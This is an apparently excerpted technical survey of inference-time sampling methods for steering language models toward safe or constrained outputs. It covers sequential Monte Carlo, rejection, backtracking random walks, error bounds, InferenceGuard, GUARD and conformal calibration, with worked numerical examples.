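Resampling less often slows the loss. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 2.37, so a program with a threshold of 2 would not resample, but would keep the unequal weights and multiply them by the next ones.

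### A correct estimate of Z, an approximate answer

The algorithm also estimates Z by multiplying the average weights from each resampling step and the end. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly Z, however few particles the algorithm uses and however poor ĥ is. For a single step, this is true because the average tilt of a few random answers has an expected value equal to the average tilt of all answers. Resampling preserves the property because each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight, and the algorithm records the average weight before resetting the weights to be equal.

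The estimate of Z is correct on average, but the returned answer does not follow the target distribution. Suppose the frozen model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and their tilts are 3 and 1. Z is then 2, and the target gives A 75% of the time. With two particles, both are A in a quarter of runs, both are B in another quarter, and there is one of each in the remaining half. The estimates of Z in these cases are 3, 1 and 2, which average to 2 across runs. But the program returns A in all of the first group, none of the second and three quarters of the third, or 62.5% of runs overall.

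The discrepancy arises because every run returns one answer, even though a run that found two As has three times the total weight of a run that found two Bs. Counting each run in proportion to its estimate of Z would bring A back to exactly 75%. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction by wrapping the whole algorithm in rejection sampling, which accepts a run with probability proportional to its estimate of Z and otherwise starts again. This makes convergence much faster when the look-ahead estimates are never off by more than a fixed factor.

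Developers can also measure the approximation's error. Zhao and colleagues show that the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, and that a variant of the algorithm containing one exact sample from the target gives one that is too high on average. If the gap between the two averages is small, the returned answers are close to the target in both directions of KL divergence. The exact sample can come from rejection sampling, which a developer can run for a test even if it is too slow for every request.

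### How much the proposal matters

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. When they drew complete stories from the frozen model and weighted them only at the end, they generally found none that qualified. Resampling with a learned look-ahead function eventually produced nearly exact samples, with the frozen model still as the proposal. A guided proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference because the proposal already contained the look-ahead information.

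Golowich and colleagues have since proved that using the frozen model as the proposal is inefficient even when the look-ahead function is perfect. The number of particles must grow at least as fast as the square root of the answer's length, whereas token-by-token reweighting needs only one particle. The inefficiency arises because particles are compared with one another, so whether one survives depends on which others happen to be in the set.

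To fix this, they replace resampling with a rejection test. The program picks a random particle from the previous step, extends it with the frozen model, and accepts the result with probability ĥ(s + v)/(c × ĥ(s)), where c is large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. It repeats this until it has K new particles. The method is exact with a single particle and a perfect look-ahead function.

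Sampling can sometimes be guided without a learned network. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses short programs to steer chatbots towards grammar that a language student is practising. A check that takes little compute looks for cues at each step, such as the word "enjoy", and a strict grammatical check runs once on the finished text. This raised the share of replies with the intended grammar from 58% to 98% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The frozen model served as the proposal, and the program returned the highest-weighted particle instead of drawing one at random, so the result shows that the method can meet a constraint, but not that it samples accurately.

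### Saving queries and checks

Recent samplers reduce the cost of each step. When a program can check the constraint token by token, the expensive part may be running the check on the whole vocabulary. The adaptive weighted rejection sampling of Lipkin and colleagues avoids most of these checks:

1. Draw a token from the frozen model and check it.
2. If it breaks the constraint, cross it off and draw from the remaining tokens until one passes.
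3. Continue drawing until a token passes a second time, and use the number of failures and the probability of the crossed-off tokens to estimate how likely a valid token was.

The first token that passes has exactly the same distribution as if the program had checked the whole vocabulary. The estimate in step 3 is unbiased, so the program can use it as a weight in sequential Monte Carlo to help drop drafts that are likely to reach a dead end. The method typically needs orders of magnitude fewer checks than checking the whole vocabulary, because an invalid token causes much delay only if it is about as probable as all the valid tokens combined.

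*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces queries to the frozen model instead. Step-by-step rejection accepts a proposed token with probability ĥ(s + v)/M, and a single bound M for all partial answers is usually far too high. If every continuation of a partial answer has about a 1% chance of ending safely, a bound of 1 rejects about 99% of proposals even though they are all equally good. A bound of 0.012 for that partial answer would accept about five in six.

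The method learns such a bound, or baseline, for each partial answer, with a setting delta that limits how often look-ahead values may exceed it:

1. Propose an extension from the frozen model.
2. Accept it with probability ĥ(s + v) divided by the baseline for s, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1.
3. After a rejection, propose again from the same partial answer. After an acceptance, move on to the next step.

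The output approximates what exact rejection would produce with the same ĥ. A smaller delta makes the match closer but requires more queries. Madhow and colleagues report an "effective N", the number of queries relative to unguided generation. On a toy problem where about one draw in a thousand earned a reward, the effective N was 5.5, compared with 69 for stepwise rejection with a single bound.

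They also asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C:

| Method | Average reward | Effective N |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Learned baselines, moderate tilt | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Learned baselines, strong tilt | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Single bound, strong tilt | 0.923 | 12.60 |

The learned baselines came close to best-of-2 or beat it, using 20% to 40% fewer queries. Their reward distribution was also closer to that of exact rejection than sequential Monte Carlo's was at any number of particles tried. These runs set delta to 0.5, where the proven error bound is too loose to guarantee anything, so the evidence for their accuracy comes only from the measurements.

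The advantage was smaller on 102 prompts not used in training. The strongest setting scored 3.85 with an effective N of 1.75, while best-of-2 scored 3.96. The effective N also excludes the compute used to train and run the look-ahead network, although that network had only 82 million parameters.

### Choosing a sampler

The choice of sampling method depends mainly on how often the frozen model answers safely and whether there is a way to judge unfinished text. The boundaries below are rough and change with the developer's budget.

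| Chance of a safe answer | Scorer reads only finished answers | Reliable look-ahead function as well |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Rejection | Rejection |
| 0.1% to 10% | Rejection, if long delays are acceptable | Token reweighting or learned baselines |
| Below 0.1% | Fixed refusal, or a different frozen model | Sequential Monte Carlo with a guided proposal |

The bottom-right entry is the least certain because a look-ahead function is hardest to train when safe answers are rare. Any sampler in that column should still run the scorer on the finished answer.

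With a graded scorer, the choice of method depends on how far the size of its scores can be trusted. If the differences between scores are meaningful and beta is moderate, soft best-of-N approximates the tilted target with few draws. If only the ranking is reliable, ordinary best-of-N works because it uses nothing else, though setting N too high favors samples that the scorer overrates. Adaptive rejection inside sequential Monte Carlo is the natural choice for rules that a program can check as the text is generated.

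Some developers want one good answer and don't care about the distribution. In mathematics, *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) finds that best-of-N is a strong baseline when applied to one chunk of text at a time. Golowich and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of 500 problems. Yet look-ahead functions with larger errors often gave higher accuracy, perhaps because they discarded wrong solutions more aggressively. When used for safety, such functions could also discard unusual but helpful answers and leave mostly refusals.

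The methods also differ in response time. Particles and best-of-N draws run in parallel and finish in a predictable amount of time, while step-by-step rejection uses fewer queries but can't continue until it accepts a candidate.

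## How estimation errors grow with length and how to correct them

A trained network's look-ahead estimates ĥ are rarely exact, so token-by-token reweighting gets each token's probability slightly wrong. These errors can add up over an answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens.

### Small errors that add up

Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-letter alphabet. The frozen model generates a, b or c with equal probability at every position, and the tilt is 1 for strings without a c and 0 for all others. Under the target distribution, each letter is therefore a or b with equal probability. If ĥ is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + epsilon whenever the latest letter is a, the reweighting sampler generates a with probability (1 + epsilon)/(2 + epsilon), which is 52.4% when epsilon is 0.1.

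For a single letter, the sampler's total variation distance from the target is only 0.024. Over 400 letters, the sampler produces about 9.5 more a's than the target does on average. This excess is about as large as the standard deviation of the number of a's under the target, which is 10, and the total variation distance is about 0.37. The excess grows in proportion to the length T, but the standard deviation grows only with √T. The distance is therefore of order epsilon × √T until it approaches its maximum of 1, and at 10,000 letters it is 0.98.

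Yet the sampler never writes a c, because ĥ is zero for any text that contains one. A sampler can therefore drift from the target without violating the constraint. This drift may not matter if a and b stand for two equally good phrasings, but if a stands for a small step towards refusing, the assistant refuses too often, even though it never gives an unsafe answer. A sampler can also violate the constraint while staying close to the target. If it follows the conditioned target 99% of the time and otherwise gives an unsafe answer, it is only 0.01 from the target in total variation.

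The drift arises because ĥ does not satisfy the backward recursion, in which each value of h is the average of the values one token later. After an a, ĥ is 4.8% higher than the average of the next estimates, and after a b it is 4.8% lower. These ratios multiply along the answer, so a string with 220 a's and 180 b's is sampled 4.3 times as often as it should be.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in this way if ĥ satisfies the recursion, which makes it the exact look-ahead function for some other tilt. Ordinary regression does not enforce the recursion. The probability that a second language model gives to the text, divided by the frozen model's probability, always satisfies it. But reweighting with that ratio reproduces the second model, so the developer would still have to train a language model to give safe answers.

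### Estimates that come one token late

In a second example, the frozen model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. Beta is 1/T, so each additional 1 multiplies the tilt by about 2.72, and the target writes a 1 with probability 0.73. The estimate for a text is the exact value for that text without its last digit.

This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it is useless for reweighting because it does not depend on the newest digit. Both 0 and 1 get the same value, so the sampler reproduces the frozen model. The average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the KL divergence from the target grows by 0.12 nats with every digit.

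A safety network could plausibly make this kind of error. For example, it might recognise a harmful sentence only once the sentence is finished, which is too late for a sampler that cannot change text it has already generated.

### Sampling with deletions

Letting the sampler delete tokens is an old idea. Botta and colleagues used a simple version that erases the last few tokens whenever a trained checker rejects the text. It then replaces them with the frozen model's most likely tokens, to return the text to something the model handles well. The developer must choose how many tokens to erase and how often, and the method is not designed to sample from a particular distribution.

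Rohatgi and colleagues replace these choices with a random walk called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It extends a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. From a partial answer s, it works as follows:

1. With probability one half, leave the text alone for this step.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token v the weight p(v | s) × ĥ(s + v), and give deletion of the last token the weight ĥ(s).
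3. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to weight.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is a complete answer. If not, start again.

An empty answer has nothing to delete, and a complete answer can only lose its last token. For complete answers, the program uses the scorer's exact tilt instead of ĥ. Without the pauses in step 1, the answer's length would always alternate between odd and even.

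The "Sure" and "Sorry" example shows how deletion corrects an error. When the network put the chance of a safe ending after "Sure" at 5% instead of 1%, plain reweighting chose "Sorry" 67% of the time instead of 91%. VGB makes the same initial choice. If the estimates one token later are accurate, however, deletion after "Sure" has a weight of 0.05 and all the continuations together have a weight of 0.01, so five moves in six are deletions. After "Sorry", the two weights are equal, so deletion and continuation are equally likely. The walk therefore enters "Sure" too often but usually deletes it on the next move.

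This correction is exact in the long run. Think of each partial answer as a point, joined by a line to every text that is one token longer, and give the line between s and s + v the weight

p(s + v) × ĥ(s + v)

where p(s + v) is the frozen model's probability of writing s + v from the start. Dividing by p(s) gives VGB's weight for adding v to s, and dividing by p(s + v) gives its weight for deleting v again. So at every point, VGB chooses among the lines in proportion to their weights. A walk of this kind settles into visiting each point in proportion to the total weight of the lines that meet there. A complete answer y has only one line, whose weight is p(y) × tilt(y), the target probability multiplied by Z. Errors in ĥ affect how much time the walk spends on unfinished text and how soon it settles, but not the relative frequencies of complete answers.

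### What VGB needs from the estimates

The main theorem assumes that the tilt is exact and that ĥ is within a factor of 1 + epsilon of h for every partial answer. VGB then comes within delta of the target in total variation after a number of steps proportional to

T² × (1 + epsilon)^4 × log(1/delta)

apart from logarithmic factors. Estimates that are wrong by up to a factor of two therefore multiply the work by at most 16, whatever the length. Plain reweighting could end up almost anywhere with errors of that size.

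The T² comes from a random walk in the answer's length. When the estimates are exact, adding and deleting a token are equally likely, so the length takes about T² steps to cover a distance of T. For 400 tokens, that is 160,000 steps, compared with 400 for ordinary generation. Only about one step in 2T is at a complete answer, so the walk must be repeated, which brings the total to about T³. Making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces the total to T², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect is close to the limit for such methods.

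A network is unlikely to be accurate on every possible text. The second theorem requires only that the averages of ĥ/h and h/ĥ under the target be at most 1 + epsilon at each length, and it allows the final tilt to be an estimate as well. Its guarantee is much weaker: for all but a fraction delta of the target's probability, VGB gives each answer at least delta/(48T(1 + epsilon)²) times its target probability. With 400 tokens, epsilon at 0.1 and delta at 0.1, an ordinary answer could be 232,000 times rarer than it should be. The theorem rules out gaps that grow exponentially with length, but it is nearly useless as a safety guarantee.

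Even the weaker condition is hard to check, because it averages the error over text from the target, while networks usually train on text from the frozen model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that low average error on the frozen model's text is not enough. In their example, the frozen model writes random binary digits, while in the target's text the first half is all zeros and one secret ending is more likely than the others. With 100 digits, the frozen model writes the required zeros once in 2^50 attempts on average, so the estimates can have negligible average error and still contain no information about the secret ending. A model that almost never refuses a certain request creates a similar problem, because the training data contain hardly any of the refusals that the sampler has to produce.

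A small absolute error isn't enough either, because if the estimate is zero where the true chance is one in a million, the sampler never takes that path. Rohatgi and colleagues find that this can be corrected if no estimate is off by more than epsilon × Z. Adding epsilon × Z to every estimate then satisfies the condition of the second theorem, with 2 × epsilon in place of epsilon. To make this correction, the developer needs to know Z, which is hardest when safe answers are rare.

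### How VGB performed

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained networks on the three-letter problem. VGB's distribution was closer to the target in KL divergence than plain reweighting's, and its advantage grew with length. They also built a problem in which accurate estimates naturally come late. At many positions, the right value depended on whether a count was odd or even, which neural networks find hard to learn, and other positions then revealed the answer. VGB found acceptable strings faster than plain reweighting, and this advantage also grew with length.

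With real language models, the gains were smaller. Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, guided by a trained network. The error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for reweighting. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct tests (37.4% and 37.0%). On strings of matching brackets, neither block-by-block method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting tested.

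In another experiment, the same model wrote 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". No trained network was needed, because ĥ was a constant raised to the number of tokens left, or zero once an "e" had appeared. In plain reweighting the constant cancels, which leaves ordinary masking. In VGB the constant sets how often the algorithm deletes tokens. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking across a wide range of constants, which suggests that even a crude estimate can reduce the awkward text that masking produces.

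These programs stopped at the first complete answer, but the theorem assumes that the walk runs for a fixed number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, if every answer is complete after one more token, stopping early gives "Sorry" 86% of the time, compared with 67% for plain reweighting and the correct 91%. The experiments therefore support deletion as a technique but don't test the exact procedure that the theorem covers.

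### Errors from one step to the next

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, instead measure error by comparing each estimate with the average of the estimates one step later. They call the mismatch the Bellman error. If the ratio of the estimate to that average always lies between 1/(1 + eta) and 1 + eta, the one-step error is eta. In the three-letter example with epsilon at 0.1, eta is 0.05.

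For plain reweighting, they prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most 2 × T × eta. Since this distance can never exceed 1, the bound is informative only if eta is below 1/(2T), or 0.00125 for 400 tokens. In the three-letter example, the bound is 40 and the actual distance is 0.37. The bound is loose there because it allows for all the errors pushing in the same direction.

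Sequential Monte Carlo can come as close to the target as the developer likes if it has enough particles. Zhu and Lu show that the work grows only polynomially with T when eta is of order 1/T. For larger errors they prove a limit on every method that draws steps from the frozen model and consults the estimates. In the worst case, coming within a third of the target in total variation takes work of order

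(1 + eta)^(2T/3)

With 300 steps, this factor is about 7 when eta is 0.01 and about 190 million when eta is 0.1.

This is consistent with the result for VGB, which tolerates errors of a factor of two at any length. VGB's theorem requires the total error of every estimate to stay within a limit, whereas the worst case depends on errors that compound. A one-step error of 10% can compound over 300 steps until the first estimate is wrong by a factor of more than a trillion. A developer therefore needs to know whether the errors accumulate or stay within a fixed factor, which a small average training loss doesn't show.

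A step can also be a whole sentence, the case Zhu and Lu mainly have in mind. If the 300 tokens form 15 sentences, the factor for a one-step error of 0.1 is only 2.6. With longer steps, errors compound fewer times, but the frozen model is less likely to propose a good step.

The polynomial bound assumes that one step never changes an estimate by more than a factor L in either direction, and it is still large. For 300 steps with L = 2 and eta = 1/300, the theorem requires about 38 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. No finite L allows a tilt of exactly zero, so the theorem does not cover the strict safe/unsafe condition.

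Zhu and Lu also correct plain reweighting with a Metropolis-Hastings test, a standard tool in statistics. The program writes one complete answer, then a second, and computes for each

R(y) = p(y) × tilt(y) / q(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the reweighting sampler writes y. It switches to the second answer with probability R(second)/R(first), or always if that ratio exceeds 1, and then repeats the comparison with a new answer. In the three-letter example, each additional a divides R by 1.1, so an answer with 20 more a's than the current one replaces it only 15% of the time. When eta is of order 1/T, the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The program writes whole answers in the ordinary way, so it is simpler to add to an existing system than VGB.

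### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues give a bound for sequential Monte Carlo that needs accurate estimates only on average. With K particles and the frozen model as the proposal,

total variation ≤ √( T² × C × (X + 1) / K )

C is the token-level coverage. X measures the error in ĥ with the chi-square divergence and is zero when ĥ is exact. X + 1 is the largest value, over all lengths, of the average of ĥ/h under the target times the average of h/ĥ.

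The formula requires fewer particles when better estimates reduce X or a better proposal reduces C, and four times as many each time the distance is halved. But it guarantees very little at practical sizes. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires 160,000 particles with only 20 steps, C at 2 and X at 1, and 24 million for the three-letter example with 400 letters, even though X is just 0.002 there. The version that replaces resampling with a rejection test needs about 36,000, because its bound shrinks to zero as the estimates become exact.

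Wrapping the algorithm in rejection sampling, as described earlier, makes the dependence on accuracy logarithmic. The guarantee is then about as good as VGB's, under the same assumption about ĥ. The calls to the language model can also run in parallel at each of the T steps, whereas VGB has to make its moves one after another.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a limit on "myopic" methods, which choose the partial answers to keep at each length without using estimates for longer text. Even if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth, such a method needs at least on the order of log T / log log T particles. The limit does not apply to VGB, which can use estimates for longer text to go back and change an earlier token. The limit is mainly theoretical, since with the theorem's constants it is less than one particle for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

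To test whether C and X predict real errors, they used a case where the exact h is known. The frozen model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target was the same network with another prompt, so h is a ratio of two probabilities that the network can compute. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose with the error in the estimates and, in a separate test, with a measure of coverage. They measured these with KL divergence because the chi-square values were too unstable to estimate well. The chi-square values were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound gave no useful guarantee, yet sequential Monte Carlo beat best-of-N and improved with more particles.

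On mathematics, however, larger errors in ĥ often went with higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues saw this on ten problems from the MATH500 benchmark when they made the estimates sharper or flatter. When a question has one right answer, the sampler can lose some valid solutions without harm if it also loses the wrong ones, so distance from the target is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Signs of trouble

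Since the bounds are too loose to certify a real system, a developer has to measure errors as the sampler runs. One useful measure is the effective sample size, which shows how many particles carry most of the weight. If 1,000 particles use the reweighted proposal in the three-letter example and the program never resamples, the effective sample size falls to about 400 after 400 letters and keeps shrinking exponentially with length. A sudden collapse at the last token, where the scorer's tilt replaces ĥ, means that the network's estimates don't match the scorer's tilt on the finished answers.

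A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because the weights can be nearly equal even when every particle has missed the same kind of answer. Repeated estimates of Z can likewise agree with one another when every run has missed the same answers.

Zhao and colleagues use a stronger test, which compares a lower and an upper estimate of log Z. The upper estimate requires an exact sample from the target, and at least one copy of that sample must survive each round of resampling. The gap between the averages of the two estimates is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of returned answers and the target.

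In the two-particle example from the previous section, where answers A and B have tilts of 3 and 1, the true log Z is 0.693. The lower average is 0.621 and the upper one is 0.759, a gap of 0.137 nats. The two KL divergences add up to 0.073 nats, which is below the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, a gap of g nats means that the total variation distance is at most √g/2, which is 0.19 here. The actual distance is 0.125.

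Confirming a distance of 0.01 this way requires a gap of at most 0.0004 nats, so the averages must cover a great many runs. If even one ordinary run ends with no safe answer, its estimate of Z is zero and the lower average is minus infinity. The developer should then count such failures directly. The test also covers only one prompt at a time. On prompts where the frozen model is almost never safe, even half a million draws may not produce the exact sample the test needs. Only the lower estimate is then available, and it cannot reveal answers the sampler has never found.

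## What can be guaranteed about the answers

A developer might promise four things about a sampler: that its answers follow a distribution close to the target, that every released answer passed the safety scorer, that the average compute per answer stays within a budget, and that no answer uses more than a fixed limit of compute.

All four guarantees can hold while the sampler produces harmful answers. Suppose the scorer gives a cost of zero to any answer in Welsh. Instructions in Welsh for making a nerve agent would then pass the scorer, add nothing to the average or total cost, and stay in the target distribution. Guaranteeing true safety also requires a bound on the scorer's errors. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove a guarantee that uses such a bound for their method of mixing candidate answers. If no risk score is wrong by more than epsilon, lowering the cap by 2 × epsilon keeps the true average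 risk within the original cap. The factor of two arises because they measure risk relative to a standard refusal, whose score may also be wrong.

### What each guarantee needs

The guarantee that every answer passed the scorer requires the fewest assumptions. The program scores the finished text and releases it only if it passes, with a fixed refusal as a fallback. This works on any prompt, including an attacker's, however poor the look-ahead estimates are. But the program can't display words as the model writes them, and it has to release exactly the text it scored.

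A limit on the average harm score holds only for a stated distribution of prompts. The penalty that Chittepu and colleagues calibrate for frozen models keeps the average within the limit if the sampler draws complete answers from the tilted target distribution and users' prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Even with a perfect scorer, the harm that the limit allows may be concentrated on a few prompts, as shown earlier.

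A sampler q needs accurate look-ahead estimates or a great many particles to get close to the target t, and, as noted earlier, it can be close in total variation and still give unsafe answers. If KL(q ‖ t) is finite, q never gives an answer that t excludes. A small KL(t ‖ q) does not guarantee this, because it is only 0.01 nats for a sampler that follows the target 99% of the time and gives unsafe answers the rest of the time.

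A final check removes unsafe answers without moving the output distribution further from the target, which is the frozen model's distribution conditioned on safety. If the program redraws from the same sampler whenever an answer fails the check, every safe answer becomes at least as probable as before. The total variation distance from the target is the sum of the amounts by which safe answers fall short of their target probabilities, so redrawing can't increase it.

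Checking during generation doesn't guarantee that outputs follow the frozen model's distribution restricted to approved answers. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks each claim as the model completes it and redraws any claim that a guardrail model flags, which is a form of masking applied to claims instead of tokens. The paper states a theorem that this method does produce the restricted distribution, provided that any answer with an unsafe opening is itself unsafe. That condition fails for a safe answer that repeats a dangerous myth before correcting it. Even when the condition holds, the "Sure" and "Sorry" example contradicts the theorem. If both openings are harmless claims in themselves, the method keeps "Sure" 90% of the time and redraws what follows until it passes, but only 9% of answers in the restricted distribution begin with "Sure".

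### A limit that holds almost surely

A limit on total cost holds almost surely if the sampler has zero probability of exceeding it. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* and use the result to build a sampler called InferenceGuard.

Ji and colleagues treat writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token. A token may incur a safety cost, and the finished answer incurs a task cost, which is the negative of its helpfulness reward. The usual version of the problem minimises the average task cost while keeping the average total safety cost below a budget d. Ji and colleagues instead want the total safety cost of every answer the sampler can produce to stay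 within d.

To achieve this, they add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and each token updates it:

z after the token = (z before the token − safety cost of the token) / gamma

The discount factor gamma makes later safety costs count slightly less. With gamma at 1 and a budget of 10, tokens with safety costs of 4, 3 and 5 reduce the remaining budget z to 6, then 3, then −2. The task cost becomes infinite whenever z is zero or less. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, because minimizing the task cost now rules out any answer that uses up its budget. Safety costs must be non-negative so that an answer can't exceed its budget and later return within it.

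The safety theorem applies to the optimal policy, the best rule for choosing tokens. If that policy has a finite average cost, its answers stay within the budget with probability 1. An over-budget answer has infinite cost, so any positive probability of producing one would make the average infinite.

The condition fails if every possible answer exceeds the budget. Otherwise it is mild, because the policy may choose any token. The objective does not include the frozen model's probabilities, so the policy can still give a refusal that the model would give once in a billion attempts. For the same reason, apart from the effect of discounting, the optimal policy always gives the most helpful answer that fits the budget, rather than tilting the frozen model's distribution.

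A second theorem shows that the policy can work from the model's internal activations instead of its text. It also shows that, as the finite penalty grows toward infinity, the optimal cost converges to its value under an infinite penalty.

### What InferenceGuard does in practice

The working program departs from the theorem in several ways:

| | Safety theorem | InferenceGuard as tested |
|---|---|---|
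| Penalty for overspending | Infinite | A large finite number |
| Choice of tokens | Exact optimum | Search over sampled continuations |
| Look-ahead | Cost under the optimal policy | Predicted outcome under the frozen model |
| No safe continuation found | Cannot happen | Continues with an unsafe one |
| Safety costs | Never negative | Negative on average in some tests |

The finite penalty matters least, since an exact optimiser would still avoid incurring it if it were large enough. The search is the bigger departure. In the main tests, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats to build an answer of up to 128 tokens. If no continuation appears safe, the program samples again while suppressing the tokens that failed. After the last retry, it continues with the candidates it has, and the published algorithm does not include a refusal as a fallback.

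The look-ahead network, which Ji and colleagues call a critic, has about 0.7 billion parameters and learned from five answers that the frozen model wrote for each training prompt. One output predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost. The critic is therefore an estimated look-ahead function of the kind described earlier, with the same risk of error on unfamiliar prompts.

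Ji and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of test answers whose total cost is at most 10:

| Frozen model | Unguided | Search alone | Search with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.5% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.9% | 99.7% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but 9% of the guided Alpaca answers exceeded a limit that the optimal policy would never exceed. The 100% result came from a model that developers had already fine-tuned for safety. The same cost model labelled the critic's training data, guided the search and graded the answers, so the rates measure how well the program satisfies that cost model. The average reported cost with Beaver was −2.94. Unless the program counts negative costs as zero, negative costs from harmless sentences can offset the costs of later harmful ones. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards,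 to future work.

### Training a proposal and checking its answers

Kim and colleagues combine fine-tuning with rejection in a method called GUARD. They need both because fine-tuning alone can't bring an answer's probability to zero, and masking distorts the distribution.

The impossibility theorem mentioned earlier shows that the difficulty extends beyond current training methods. In the proof, the frozen model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the filter checks the solution, so the conditioned distribution contains only solvable puzzles. If a next-token model matched this distribution exactly, we could tell whether a puzzle has a solution from the probability the model gives to the puzzle alone. If the model also ran in polynomial time, this would be a fast method for problems that probably have no fast method.

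GUARD therefore trains a copy of the model to approximate the conditioned target, draws answers from the copy, and returns the first one that passes the filter. Let a be the trained copy's distribution, A the share of its answers that pass, and f the distribution after filtering. For an answer that passes, f(y) = a(y)/A. Taking logarithms and averaging under the target t gives

KL(t ‖ a) = KL(t ‖ f) − log A

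Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing the copy closer to the target limits both the remaining distortion and the number of rejected draws. In the three-answer example, the target is 85.7% helpful answers and 14.3% refusals. Suppose the trained copy gives 80% helpful answers, 15% refusals and 5% unsafe answers. KL(t ‖ a) is then 0.052 nats, of which 0.051 comes from rejected draws and 0.001 from distortion. The filtered copy needs 1.05 draws per request on average, while the frozen model needs 1.43.

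Kim and colleagues tested the method on rules unrelated to safety. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, includes the word "amazing" in only 0.23% of 30-token texts, so rejection sampling takes about 435 draws to find one. A trained copy included it 41.6% of the time, or once in 2.4 draws. For stories that begin badly and end happily, training raised a GPT-2 model's pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Prompting the model to follow the rule also raised the pass rate, but made the texts less varied and put "amazing" near the beginning. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which would reach the exact target distribution if run long enough, converged very slowly.

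Fine-tuning never reduces the chance of an unsafe answer to zero, but a model that gave one unsafe answer in a trillion requests would be safe enough for nearly any purpose. In practice, though, nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. A filter gives certainty without testing, but, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, only that answers follow the rule it implements.

### Calibrating against true harm

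Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods that set a threshold from labelled examples. If the labels record true harm, the resulting guarantee is about harm. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the basic result for filters that accept or refuse a machine's proposed actions.

A developer could collect n harmful answers, score each for harm and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To let through at most a fraction delta of new harmful answers, the developer sets the threshold at the score in position delta × (n + 1), rounded down, and releases only answers that score below it. With 999 harmful answers and a delta of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

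The result requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls below the threshold at most 1% of the time. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition if the developer fixed the scorer beforehand. An attacker who searches for answers that fool the scorer violates it. The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. With continuous scores, about one set in twenty gives a true rate above 1.6%.

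Repeated sampling can also undo the guarantee. Suppose the frozen model always gives harmful answers to some prompt, and each answer independently has a 1% chance of passing the filter. A program that samples until an answer passes, up to 100 times, will then release a harmful answer 63% of the time. The developer therefore has to calibrate the whole sampling procedure.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, do this for factual errors. They condition the frozen model on answers that score above a threshold, and choose the threshold so that the average true loss is at most alpha. They also mix in an abstention, such as "I don't know", with a small weight beta, so that some acceptable answer always exists. In the idealised version, a reweighted average of the calibration losses must stay below alpha after adding a margin of

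1 / (beta × (n + 1))

The margin allows for the largest loss that the new prompt could add. It is 2% with beta at 0.05 and 1,000 calibration prompts. Certifying an average loss of 0.1% would take about 20,000 prompts, even if no calibration answer contained an error. This version also needs the exact normalising constant for each prompt. The practical version estimates the constants from a pool of sampled answers, and controls the risk of answers drawn from such a pool.

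This guarantee holds even with an inaccurate scorer, which mainly causes more abstentions. It requires exchangeable prompts and the true loss of every calibration answer. Emmenegger and colleagues tested it on biographies and mathematics. To use it for safety, people would have to judge thousands of answers for harm.

Kang and colleagues also calibrate their sampler, but they define risk as the guardrail's own rating. With 1,000 calibration answers and an average rated risk of 2%, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3% at 90% confidence. Harmful text that the guardrail rates as safe counts as having no risk.

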